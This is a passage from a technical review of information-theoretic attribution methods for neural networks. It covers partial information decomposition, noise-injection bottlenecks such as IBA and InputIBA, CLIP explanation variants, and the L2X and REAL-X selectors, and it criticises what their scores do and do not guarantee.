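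An analyst who can query the original model could create those independent inputs, since the model returns an output for any row. But *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that combining correlated features independently can force a model to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data, and some combinations may be physically impossible. The original model's outputs for such rows may be a poor guide to how it handles real applicants. Even a perfect match on every possible row would establish only which inputs affect the output, because different internal computations can produce the same outputs.

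### How to divide the input

The allocation also depends on what counts as a variable, as the different splits of the *Mona Lisa* showed. In the exclusive-or example, the best solution takes 1 bit from each column when β is below ½. If we replace the second column with one that records whether the two bits differ, the table still contains exactly the same information, but the best solution takes 1 bit from the new column and nothing from the first, for any β below 1. The first column's share of the explanation falls from half to zero, even though its entries are the same.

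Another option is to group columns by giving them a shared encoder. If one encoder receives both copies of a duplicated bit, the pair reliably gets 1 bit, and the allocation no longer includes an arbitrary choice about how to divide that bit between the copies. However, the group's total doesn't show which column supplied the information. Putting all the columns in one group is the same as using a single bottleneck.

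Unlike a table column, a pixel position doesn't keep its meaning from one example to the next. It may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in another, so an average number of bits for that position doesn't describe any particular thing. Much of the allocation between neighbouring pixels is also arbitrary because they are nearly identical. And an encoder that receives only one pixel can't detect an edge or a shape, so it has to send raw colour for the decoder to compare.

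The number of pixels makes this worse. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an error of 0.01 bits in each estimate could add up to about 500 bits. Larger patches reduce the number of codes and let each encoder recognise more, but they show less precisely where the evidence is.

In text, the fifth word can be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Sharing one encoder across all words avoids tying the code to a position, but if the encoder receives only one word at a time, its code for "good" can't depend on whether the word follows "not". The code must therefore carry enough information for the decoder to determine that. Giving the encoder the surrounding words too would make each word's code more useful, but the bits would no longer come from that word alone.

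Murphy and Bassett's shared encoders worked well on glass particles, partly because a particle's position relative to the centre has the same meaning in every neighbourhood.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, addresses overlap directly by separating the information that several variables hold about an outcome into redundant, synergistic and unique information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two with a pair of letters. If both contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because neither letter reveals the message alone. Unique information is available from only one of the variables.

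For two variables, the parts satisfy three equations:

I(X_1;Y) = R + Q_1

I(X_2;Y) = R + Q_2

I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + Q_1 + Q_2 + S

R is the redundant information, Q_1 and Q_2 are the unique parts, and S is the synergy. For the duplicated bit, R = 1 and the other terms are zero, so both columns get the same description and neither is arbitrarily favored. For the exclusive-or of two fair bits, S = 1 and the other terms are zero.

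*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives an example that combines unique, redundant and synergistic information. The outcome consists of three independent fair bits, A, B and C. The first variable contains A, B and an encrypted copy of C, while the second contains B and the key. A is therefore 1 bit of unique information in the first variable, B is 1 redundant bit because both variables contain it, and C is 1 synergistic bit because decrypting it requires both variables.

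A distributed bottleneck would divide this input differently. For β below ½, the best solution takes four bits in all: A, the encrypted C, the key, and B from either variable. The allocation is 3 and 1 or 2 and 2, depending on where B comes from. For β between ½ and 1, the best solution leaves out C, because encoding it takes two bits and provides only one bit about the outcome, and the allocation becomes 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. Unlike the decomposition, which counts bits about the outcome, the bottleneck counts bits taken from the inputs. Because the decomposition describes the data, it can't show which copy of B a trained model uses.

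The three equations contain four unknowns, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy, but they have not agreed on one. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and show that some of the properties people want are incompatible. The original measure gave 1 bit of redundancy when the outcome recorded two independent input bits, even though those inputs shared no information.

Part of the answer does not depend on that definition. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

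I(X_1;Y|X_2) = Q_1 + S

which is the information that X_1 adds once X_2 is known. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) uses the decomposition to argue that conditional measures like this are better for choosing features than measures of each feature alone. The conditional measure is 0 for a duplicate and 1 bit for an input to the exclusive-or, whereas the information each input holds alone is 1 bit and 0.

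The other obstacle is the number of terms. Two variables have only four, but larger sets also have mixed terms, such as information available either from X_1 or from X_2 and X_3 together. Murphy and Bassett report 5 × 10²² terms for eight inputs and say the number for their ten-input circuit is unknown. The distributed bottleneck gives one allocation per variable at each β, and they ran it on 100 densities. They suggest using it first to find the variables worth decomposing further.

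Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, make the output manageable by reporting how much information each feature shares with the outcome, how much it contributes to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. Fifty columns would need 150 numbers. They tested the method on synthetic data and on case studies from genetics and neuroscience. For a duplicated column, such numbers should show a full bit of information and mark it as redundant, which a reader could not learn from an allocation of zero alone.

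## Adding noise inside a trained network

A distributed bottleneck explains only the model that contains it. If the bank trains such a model to imitate the credit model it already runs, the imitator may match the outputs while using different columns. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) work on the existing network instead. Their technique, noise-injection attribution, keeps the network's weights fixed, replaces part of the signal at one layer with random noise, and searches for the most noise that can be added while the network still makes its prediction. Places in the layer that must stay free of noise to preserve the prediction get high scores.

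Schulz and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Both are convolutional networks, which arrange the features in each layer as a grid laid over the image. In the layers where the noise is added, the grid has 28 by 28 locations with 512 numbers at each. Each number is a unit, so each of these layers has about 400,000 units.

### From an image to a heat map

The procedure for one image goes as follows:

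1. Run a sample of images through the network and record the mean and variance of each unit in the chosen layer.
2. Run the image in question up to that layer, which gives its features R.
3. Replace them with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the unit. Each unit has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the unit passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains.
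4. Run Z through the rest of the network. Add the cross-entropy for the target class to β times the total KL cost of all the units.
5. Adjust the λ values, known together as the mask, by gradient descent to lower this sum.
6. Add up the costs of the 512 units at each location and stretch the resulting 28 by 28 map to the size of the image.

Replacing part of the signal with noise, instead of adding noise to the full signal, keeps the values from growing larger than the later layers were trained to handle.

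The search begins with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so the network works almost normally at first. It takes ten steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, so each heat map requires 100 runs. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during the search. Without the blur, the mask tends to settle into a grid pattern because some layers of the network skip positions. In one of their heat maps, the faces of two monkeys have up to 3 bits per pixel and a nearby tree has almost none. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) uses the same objective on classifiers of chest X-rays.

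### The cost of one unit

The KL cost compares the noisy unit with the pure noise that would replace it. To calculate it, let z be the unit's distance from its mean in standard deviations. On this scale the noisy unit is a Gaussian with mean λz and standard deviation 1 − λ, and the reference is a standard normal. The KL formula for a Gaussian code, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), then becomes

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z²] − ½ nats

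This gives the following costs in bits:

| λ | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |

A unit exactly at its mean still incurs a penalty, because a partly open mask lets through the information that the unit is near its mean.

The table also shows that the heat map depends on z as well as the mask. With λ = 0.5 for both, a unit two standard deviations from its mean scores more than twice as high as one at its mean, even if both matter equally to the prediction. When β is very small, the mask hardly moves from its starting value, and nearly all the differences in the map come from z. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, saw this in a language model, where an extremely small β made the scores no more useful than the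 raw activations.

As λ approaches 1, the noise disappears and the information term becomes infinite, the same problem as with deterministic networks. At the starting value of 0.993, the formula gives an average of about 7.2 bits per unit, or 2.9 million bits for the layer. This total can't be the amount of information the layer holds about the image, because storing the whole image, at 224 by 224 pixels with three 8-bit colours, takes only 1.2 million bits.

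The method overestimates the information for two reasons. The first is that mixing in noise reduces the variance of a unit's activations, so they no longer match the reference distribution. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and λ is 0.5 for every image, the variance is halved. The noisy unit then carries exactly 0.5 bits about the original, but the estimate averages 0.64 bits. The second and larger source of error is overlap between units. If two units always have the same value, their noisy versions together carry 0.79 bits, but their estimates add up to 1.28. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that units are generally not independent and point out that the error is always an overestimate.

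They also say that measuring in bits allows comparisons between models. Such comparisons are doubtful because the information in different channels overlaps, so a network with more redundant channels can have a higher total without using more information.

### Fitted masks and predicted masks

Schulz and colleagues call the procedure above, which fits a new mask to each image, the Per-Sample Bottleneck. Their alternative, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a small second network to predict the mask. The image first goes through the classifier without noise, and the second network takes features from several depths as input and outputs a λ for each unit. The image then goes through the classifier again with the noise added. Training the second network takes the whole training set, but afterwards it can predict a mask for a new image without any fitting. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend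 fitting a mask to each image, because this did better in their tests and requires only the means and variances of the features.

Fitted masks can change a network's wrong prediction to the correct one. ResNet-50 gave the correct label for 76.0% of the test images without noise, 98.4% with fitted masks and 66.0% with predicted masks. (Both kinds of mask used β = 10/k, where k is the number of units, so the penalty was ten times the average information per unit.) Fitting optimises the mask for the correct label, so the mask can hide features that favour a wrong one. For roughly a fifth of the images, the heat map explains a correct prediction that the network did not make without the mask. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by using the network's own prediction as the target, although the fitted mask may still contribute to that prediction.

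Because the method also hides evidence against the predicted class, a low score can mean either that a region has no effect on the prediction or that it counts against it. For example, an irrelevant patch of sky and a second animal that pulls the network towards another class can both score near zero.

### What a cost of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues claim that if an area scores zero, the network did not need information from it for the prediction. The formula gives a unit a score of zero only when λ = 0, which replaces the unit's value with noise that does not depend on the image. Later layers then cannot respond to what the unit would have contained. If the network still predicts the class, it can do so without that unit.

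The last step is valid only if the network still makes the same prediction with the noise in place. At β = 100/k, accuracy with fitted masks fell to 42.7%. At 1000/k and above, the search discarded all the information and the probability of the correct class went to 0. The heat map was then uniform, with almost no information at any location, although the network needed some of them. A heat map should therefore come with the probability that the network assigned to the target while the noise was in place.

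A location that the prediction doesn't need may still affect it. As Schulz and colleagues write, "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the network to predict "dog". Keeping both clear incurs about twice the information penalty of keeping one, so the search tends to cover one with noise. The covered dog gets a score near zero, even if the network normally responds to both. The duplicated column in the credit table illustrates the same problem. Schulz and colleagues mention images with several objects as a case where their method may discard evidence, and add that the random noise can make heat maps vary slightly between runs.

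The guarantee thus means that the clear locations were enough for the prediction. It doesn't show that the prediction would change without them or that the network ignored the other locations.

In practice the scores are also only close to zero, because the function that keeps λ between 0 and 1 never reaches either end. Small scores can add up over a large area. A background of 10,000 pixels at 0.001 bits each would look blank on a heat map, but its total of 10 bits is about enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. That total is an upper bound, so the background may carry much less information. To rule out the background, an analyst needs its total score, not its colour on the map. The scores also describe the network with noise added, and its activations may then be unlike any that occurred in training.

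### Why a deep location is not an input variable

The guarantee applies to locations in a layer, but people read the heat map as if it applied to the image itself. Each code in the distributed bottleneck depends on only one input variable, whereas a location in the middle of a network has already combined information from a wide area of the image.

The size of that area follows from the network's design. In VGG-16, the noise goes in after eight convolutions and three pooling steps. Each convolution combines a 3 by 3 block of neighbours, and each pooling step halves the grid. One location on the resulting grid corresponds to a cell 8 pixels wide on the heat map, but its features depend on a square 60 pixels wide. That square has 3,600 pixels, compared with 64 in the cell. Each pixel away from the border contributes to the features at about 56 locations.

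A high score for a cell can therefore be due to something outside it. If a dog's ear lies 20 pixels from the centre of a cell, the features there may already encode "ear nearby", and the heat map will then show the bits on the grass beside the ear. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because noise at one location removes only that location's copy of the information about a pixel, and dozens of other locations may still have one.

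An earlier layer mixes less information from different parts of the input, but its features are further from the network's output and the Gaussian reference fits them less well. Schulz and colleagues chose layers that still contain local information, and noted that a later layer with a coarser grid gives a blurrier map.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a 12-layer transformer that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained versions of BERT for tasks such as judging film reviews, then added noise after one layer at a time. They scored each token by adding up the estimated information that passed through its units. In one positive review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of contradictory sentences, "never" stood out from layer 7 onwards.

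In a transformer, however, attention lets every token take in information from every other token, so a single layer can mix the whole text. Jiang and colleagues got their most useful scores after layers 1, 8 and 9. They explain the layer 1 result by saying that tokens are still distinct there and probably carry the sentiment of individual words. This is plausible, although the output of layer 1 has already been through one round of attention. After nine rounds, at layer 9, the features at "never" may describe the relationship between the two sentences. The score shows where BERT stores that information, which isn't necessarily at the word it came from.

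Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, encountered this problem in models that classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. In PointNet, which computes features for each point separately, a learned mask gave some points clearly higher scores than others. In PointNet++, which groups neighbouring points, nearly every point got a high score. Li and colleagues say this is because each point's features are entangled with those of its neighbours. They therefore add noise at the masked points, hoping to remove what is specific to a point while keeping a rough description of its surroundings. They also want the selected points to form parts that people recognise, such as the pot under a plant. This makes the result easier to read and more plausible to people, but a network may well rely on points that form no recognisable part.

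### Masks on the pixels themselves

Masking the input avoids the mixing, since each input pixel contains only itself. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the original method fails when moved directly to the input because of its Gaussian reference. This reference is reasonable for deep layers but overstates the information in early ones, so the search removes too much. In the paper's example photograph, a broom fades from the heat map as noise is added closer to the first layer of VGG-16.

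InputIBA has three steps. It first fits an ordinary mask at a deep layer. It then searches for a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of features at that layer as the deep mask does. It does this by training a network that generates noisy inputs against a second network that learns to distinguish the resulting features from the target ones. Finally, it fits a second mask to the input, using the noisy version instead of plain noise as the reference.

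Write g for the share of a pixel that the earlier step lets through and Λ for its value in the final mask. The cost of the pixel is

ln[(1 − gΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + z²Λ²(1 − g)²] / [2(1 − gΛ)²] − ½ nats

If g = 0, this is the original formula. If g = 1, the formula gives zero for every Λ below 1, so the search can keep the pixel without a penalty. With z = 2 and Λ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.18 bits at g = 0, about 0.50 bits at g = 0.5 and 0 bits at g = 1.

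This makes the information penalty small for keeping pixels that the deep mask depends on, but it changes what the penalty measures. Because the reference now contains part of the image, a pixel can be almost fully visible and still add nothing to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the mask Λ as the attribution. Their scores have the full resolution of the image but are no longer measured in bits, and the argument about unneeded areas now requires Λ = 0 rather than a penalty of zero. The deep mask also influences the result, since if it keeps only one of two dogs, the other dog's pixels start at a disadvantage.

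An input mask also works for networks without a spatial grid. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running summary, to judge film reviews. In a sample review, the input mask picked out the relevant words, but noise at a hidden layer did not, probably because the hidden features at each word also summarise the words before it. However, a person judged which words were relevant, so the example is better evidence that the mask's results look plausible to people than that they show what the network relied on.

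### Several layers at once

If deep locations mix information differently at different depths, heat maps from different layers should disagree. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that they do in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each as a token. For one image and one prediction, adding noise at one layer produced a map that highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlighted the top and the bottom of some wheels. In another image, the highlight moved from a person holding a racket to the racket. Maps from distant layers were less alike than maps from nearby ones, and no layer gave the best map for most images.

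Averaging the maps from all the layers helped only on images that the model classified with high confidence. Hong and colleagues instead add noise at a series of layers and use the same λ for a given token at each layer. All the units of a token also share that λ, because a unit in one layer has no counterpart in the next. Each layer receives the noisy output of the previous one, and the loss includes a penalty averaged across the layers. They claim that whatever the mask discards is unnecessary in all of these layers.

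Sharing one mask across layers produces a single map instead of several, but it assumes that a token's position means the same thing at every layer. If the evidence starts at the racket and attention later moves it to a patch of background, the mask has to keep both positions open at every layer, and the map no longer shows which one was the source. In the smaller of the two model sizes that Hong and colleagues list, the noise also begins only at layer 4. A patch can pass its content to other patches before that, so a λ of zero from layer 4 onwards doesn't prove that the model could do without that part of the image.

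### Images and captions

CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and measures how well they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Because CLIP has no class label for a mask to preserve, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) use this match as the target in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. To explain the image, they search for a mask that lets through little information while keeping the image's match with the caption high. They explain the caption in the same way, using its match with the image.

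They also replace the matched noise with noise of a fixed size σ and compare it with a standard normal reference. A fully masked unit then has a penalty of ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, which is zero only if σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, a unit that transmits nothing still adds 0.46 bits to the penalty. The analyst has to choose σ, β and the layer separately for images and texts. β also loses its meaning as an exchange rate, because the penalty is in nats and the reward is a similarity that can change by at most 2.

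*Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic, 2024) adds an attention step that adjusts the target according to which parts of the caption matter for the image and which parts of the image matter for the caption. This is meant to capture every object that appears in both. But the attention step has parameters that are not part of CLIP, so the map may reflect what that step emphasises as well as what CLIP uses.

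Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, make three main criticisms of these methods:

- Random noise can lead the search to different masks on different runs.
- The results depend heavily on β.
- KL costs are never negative, so a map can't mark evidence against a match. In their example, the method of Wang and colleagues highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog.

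They add that the cost measures how much of a feature survives and not what the feature does to the prediction.

They claim more about β than their evidence supports. They say that changing it can produce entirely different explanations, and cite Wang and colleagues for its influence. But Schulz and colleagues found similar heat maps at β = 0.1/k and β = 1/k, a tenfold difference, and useless ones at 1000/k and above. So a bad choice of β will make the map meaningless, but a moderate change need not alter the explanation much.

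The narrowing bottleneck removes both the noise and β. It multiplies all the features z at one layer by a single number λ and moves λ from 0 to 1. The score of a feature is its value times the average effect that a small change in it would have along the way:

A_i = z_i ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂(λz_i) dλ

Here S is the similarity between image and text, and a location's score is the sum of its features' scores. All the scores add up to the similarity with the features fully on minus the similarity with them fully off. Suppose S = 0.5a − 0.2b, where a is a dog feature, b is a cat feature, and both equal 1. The scores are 0.5 and −0.2, and the total is 0.3. The negative score means that the cat now counts as evidence against the match.

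This solves the three problems, but hardly anything of the bottleneck is left. Halving every feature without adding noise loses no information, since a later layer could double them again. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the bound on the information grows in proportion to λ²/σ², so for every λ above zero it becomes infinite as the noise σ vanishes. The scores use the formula of integrated gradients, an older attribution method, applied to a hidden layer and starting from all-zero features. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes the total score as equal to the mutual information lost, but that is true only if cosine similarity is used in place of mutual information, so the scores are shares of a similarity and not bits. A score of zero also guarantees less than before, because a feature that raises the similarity at some values of λ and lowers it at others can average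 out to zero.

Two settings remain, the layer and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, layer 9 was by far the best for explaining text, while layers 3 and 6 were often better for images. One of the text scores got worse on all three datasets as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20, which is odd because more steps should make the approximation more accurate.

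A more recent variant deals with captions that don't fit their images. The earlier methods reward a mask for preserving the match with the image's caption, so they highlight something even if the caption is about something else. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, train an extra branch that predicts how unreliable each pair is. For an unreliable pair, the method adds more noise and gives less weight to preserving the match, so the heat map fades. This is sensible for someone who wants to know where the caption's subject is. But an auditor may want to know which part of the image led CLIP to give a wrong caption a high score, and a faded map doesn't show that.

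### Large language models

Noise-injection bottlenecks for large language models that generate text are hard to find. The text experiments described above used BERT, a small recurrent network and the text half of CLIP, none of which generates text. *Noiser* (2025) perturbs the inputs of models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but it limits the size of the noise rather than the number of bits that get through. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns masks for Llama and Qwen models, but the masks cover attention heads and other internal components, so the scores don't show which words of the prompt mattered.

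Part of the difficulty is probably the amount of computation required. A fitted mask explains one prediction, and a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. With the 100 runs per mask that Schulz and colleagues use, explaining each token of a 500-token answer would take 50,000 runs of the model. The other obstacle is that attention layers mix information between tokens. Large language models have dozens of these layers, so the features at a token deep in the network can contain information from any earlier part of the prompt. Adding noise to those features shows whether the model relies on that position in the network, not whether it relies on the word there.

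## Selectors that can give away the answer

Fitting a noise mask takes about 100 runs of the network for every explanation, while a trained selector needs only one run of its own. The selector reads the whole input and picks a few parts, and a second network, the predictor, has to reproduce the model's output from those parts alone. The predictor's success doesn't prove that the chosen parts contain what the model relied on, because the predictor also sees which parts the selector chose, and that choice can reveal the answer even if the parts themselves contain no information about it.

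### Learning to pick k parts

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced a selector called L2X in *Learning to Explain*. The analyst sets the number of parts to choose, k, and the selector is trained to maximise I(X_S;Y), where S is the set of chosen parts, X_S is their values, and Y is the output of the model under study. Only the selector and the predictor are trained, while the model stays fixed. Since the model supplies the outputs, training needs no labels.

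L2X uses the same kind of bound as the variational bottleneck and minimises the predictor's cross-entropy, −E[log q(Y|X_S)], where q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of Y given the selected inputs X_S. One predictor handles every subset, with the hidden inputs set to zero.

Selection is awkward for gradient descent. A part is either in or out, so a small change in the selector's weights usually changes nothing. L2X therefore uses a softened version of random sampling during training:

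1. The selector gives each part i a probability p_i.
2. L2X adds random noise G_i, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to each log p_i. Taking the part with the highest total would be the same as drawing one part at random with these probabilities.
3. Instead of taking only the highest, L2X gives each part a share, exp[(log p_i + G_i)/τ] divided by the sum of this quantity over all parts.
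4. It repeats this k times with new noise, keeps the largest share that each part received, and multiplies the part by it.

Lowering the temperature τ moves the shares closer to 0 or 1. If there are only two parts and their totals differ by 0.2, their shares are 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. After training, the analyst takes the k parts with the largest weights.

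In one test, L2X selected ten words from each film review that a network had judged. Given only those words, the network reached the same verdict as on the full text about 91% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of the reviews. In another test, with a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, four of the 49 patches in an image were enough to reproduce 95.8% of the network's predictions.

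### Bottlenecks on the selection

Bang and colleagues (2021) added a compression term in their variational information bottleneck for interpretation (VIBI). If T is the selected part of the input, VIBI maximises I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), so the selection has to be brief as well as sufficient. In both VIBI and L2X, the explained model stays fixed and a second network imitates it. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) contrasts VIBI's objective with that of L2X, which minimises only the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions. XCR replaces the explained model's outputs with the true labels and reports selections that are as good or better, but a selector trained on the true labels no longer explains the model.

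Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, used a bottleneck to set the length of rationales, the extracts from a text on which a model bases its prediction. They don't start from a finished model. An explainer network and a predictor learn the task together from labelled examples. The explainer gives each sentence j a probability θ_j of being in the rationale, and the loss is

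E[−log q(y|m⊙x)] + β Σ D(θ_j ‖ π)

where m⊙x is the text with unselected sentences masked out. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no draws, one with probability θ_j and the other with a fixed probability π. The analyst might set π to 0.1 if people tend to mark a tenth of a text as relevant. Training uses the same Gumbel trick as L2X, and at test time the method takes the top-ranked sentences up to the share π.

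This penalty is zero when the explainer includes each sentence with probability π regardless of the text. With ten sentences and π = 0.1, including one sentence for certain adds log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and excluding the other nine for certain adds about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 4.7. The penalty limits how much the mask depends on the text. Paranjape and colleagues point out that it does not limit what the visible sentences contain, since a mask that always shows everything is also independent of the text. They avoid that case by keeping π below one half.

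On film reviews, the bottleneck model scored 84.0 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 91.0 for a model that read the full text and 78.6 for one with a simple penalty on the number of sentences. On a fact-checking task, the scores were 84.7, 89.5 and 83.1, in the same order. The bottleneck gave a better trade-off between length and accuracy than the simple penalty on all five classification tasks tested.

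A prediction is described as faithful to its rationale if it relies only on the selected text. The predictor meets this condition, but the explainer reads the whole input, so its choice of text could reveal the answer. A choice that can carry 4.7 bits is more than enough to encode a positive-or-negative verdict, which takes 1 bit.

### One grey pixel

Suppose a model sorts equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and the top-left and bottom-right pixels are the same grey in every photograph. A selector can recognise the animal from the whole image, then show the predictor only the top-left pixel for a cat or the bottom-right pixel for a dog. The predictor learns which animal each position stands for. Its predictions are perfect and the selection could hardly be smaller, so training doesn't reward the selector for showing ears or whiskers instead.

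The information that reaches the predictor has two sources:

I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S)

I(S;Y) measures how much the selector's choice of parts reveals about the label, and I(X_S;Y|S) measures how much the contents of those parts add. In this example, the whole bit comes from the choice. Someone who knows only that the top-left pixel is grey should still give a cat a probability of 50%, but a predictor that has learned how the selector chooses pixels gives it 100%.

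*Explaining by Removing* (2020) states that L2X's mutual-information interpretation holds only if the predictor's output matches the distribution of Y given the values of the chosen parts. L2X violates this condition here because its predictor learns alongside the selector and can use which parts were chosen, as well as their values.

A selector's choice of inputs can usually carry far more information than is needed to encode the answer. Choosing one pixel from a 28 by 28 image can convey up to 9.6 bits, choosing four patches from 49 up to 17.7 bits, and choosing ten words from a 231-word review, the average length in the L2X experiment, up to about 56 bits.

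In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that the objective rewards selectors that give away the answer. If the input determines the class and has at least as many parts as there are classes, a selector penalized for the number of parts it shows will show at most one at the optimum. Their argument also covers uncertain labels, because different selections can stand for different probabilities.

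A selector trained with the same objective can hide a variable that determines which other variables matter. In the paper's medical example, doctors want to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a test for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is more useful than a chest X-ray. If the test is normal, the X-ray is more useful. A selector can show the scan for patients with abnormal results and the X-ray for the rest, without ever showing troponin. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives, but a doctor reading the explanation would conclude that troponin played no part.

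### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues prevent the two networks from developing a shared code by training the predictor separately. During this training, each part of the input stays visible with probability ½, regardless of the input. The pattern of hidden parts therefore carries no information about the class, and the predictor can learn only from the visible values. It would assign 50% each to cat and dog if given only a grey corner pixel, so a selector trained with this predictor would do better to show an ear.

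They call the resulting selector REAL-X. They also use a predictor trained in this way, EVAL-X, to test selections made by other methods. On handwritten digits, they chose the smallest selections that kept each method's accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved with whole images:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
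| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The L2X result is the grey-pixel example in practice. The value of a single pixel cannot distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy, so nearly all the information must have come from the pixel's position. When measured with EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy was about the same as always guessing the most common digit.

INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together, but it penalises the number of parts it selects instead of fixing that number. Its drop is harder to interpret because it chose much the same pixels for every digit, which suggests poor training as well as encoding. BASE-X is the most informative comparison for REAL-X because the two are trained the same way, except that BASE-X's predictor learns from the selector's choices. BASE-X represented some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

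EVAL-X may also score very sparse selections too low, because its training images were much less sparse. If each of 784 pixels stays visible with probability ½, almost every training image shows between 350 and 434 of them. Jethani and colleagues got similar results from EVAL-X and from separate models trained for each subset, but that comparison is practical only for a small number of subsets. REAL-X also has an advantage in this test, because its selections were optimized for a predictor trained in the same way as the evaluator.

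L2X does not always fail this badly. The original experiments with review words and digit patches tested L2X's selections on the explained network, which had not been trained on them and so could not have learned a code from them. The network's predictions from the selections usually matched its predictions from the full inputs, which suggests that many of the selections had useful content. But the network had also not been trained on mostly blank inputs, which weakens the test.

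On chest X-rays, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing because the two classes were about equally common. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. The rankings are good evidence that radiologists find the selections useful, but they measure plausibility to people rather than whether the model relies on the selected inputs.

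### What counts as encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let v be a set of parts and a their values. An explanation encodes if, among inputs where those parts have those values, learning that the selector chose v changes the probability of the label:

p(y | x_v = a, selector chose v) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

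A selector gives away the answer if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the choice of which inputs to show carries information about the label that the visible values do not. Otherwise, the visible values contain all the information about the label that the explanation does.

One of their examples shows why random subsets are only a partial remedy. The input is three independent fair bits, a, b and c. With 90% probability, the label equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. Suppose the selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label correctly 70% of the time. Knowing that the selector chose a also reveals that c = 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%, so the explanation encodes.

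EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability of the correct label given the visible values alone. In bits, with scores closer to zero being better, the exact scores are as follows:

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X score | Information added by the choice |
|---|---|---|
| c and whichever bit it points to | −0.47 | 0 |
| a or b, depending on c | −0.64 | 0.15 |
| a every time | −0.88 | 0 |
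| c every time | −1.00 | 0 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the best explanation under EVAL-X never encodes. But an analyst who allows only one bit per explanation will get the encoding explanation, because it scores higher than both non-encoding alternatives.

In simulations that limited REAL-X to one input variable, its explanation matched this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs. In a second experiment, each image had two animal pictures and a colour that determined which picture was relevant. REAL-X could show only one patch, and for every image it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tests, which set no such limit, REAL-X had selected the controlling variable every time, while the other methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. The remedy therefore works much better when the explanation can include everything relevant.

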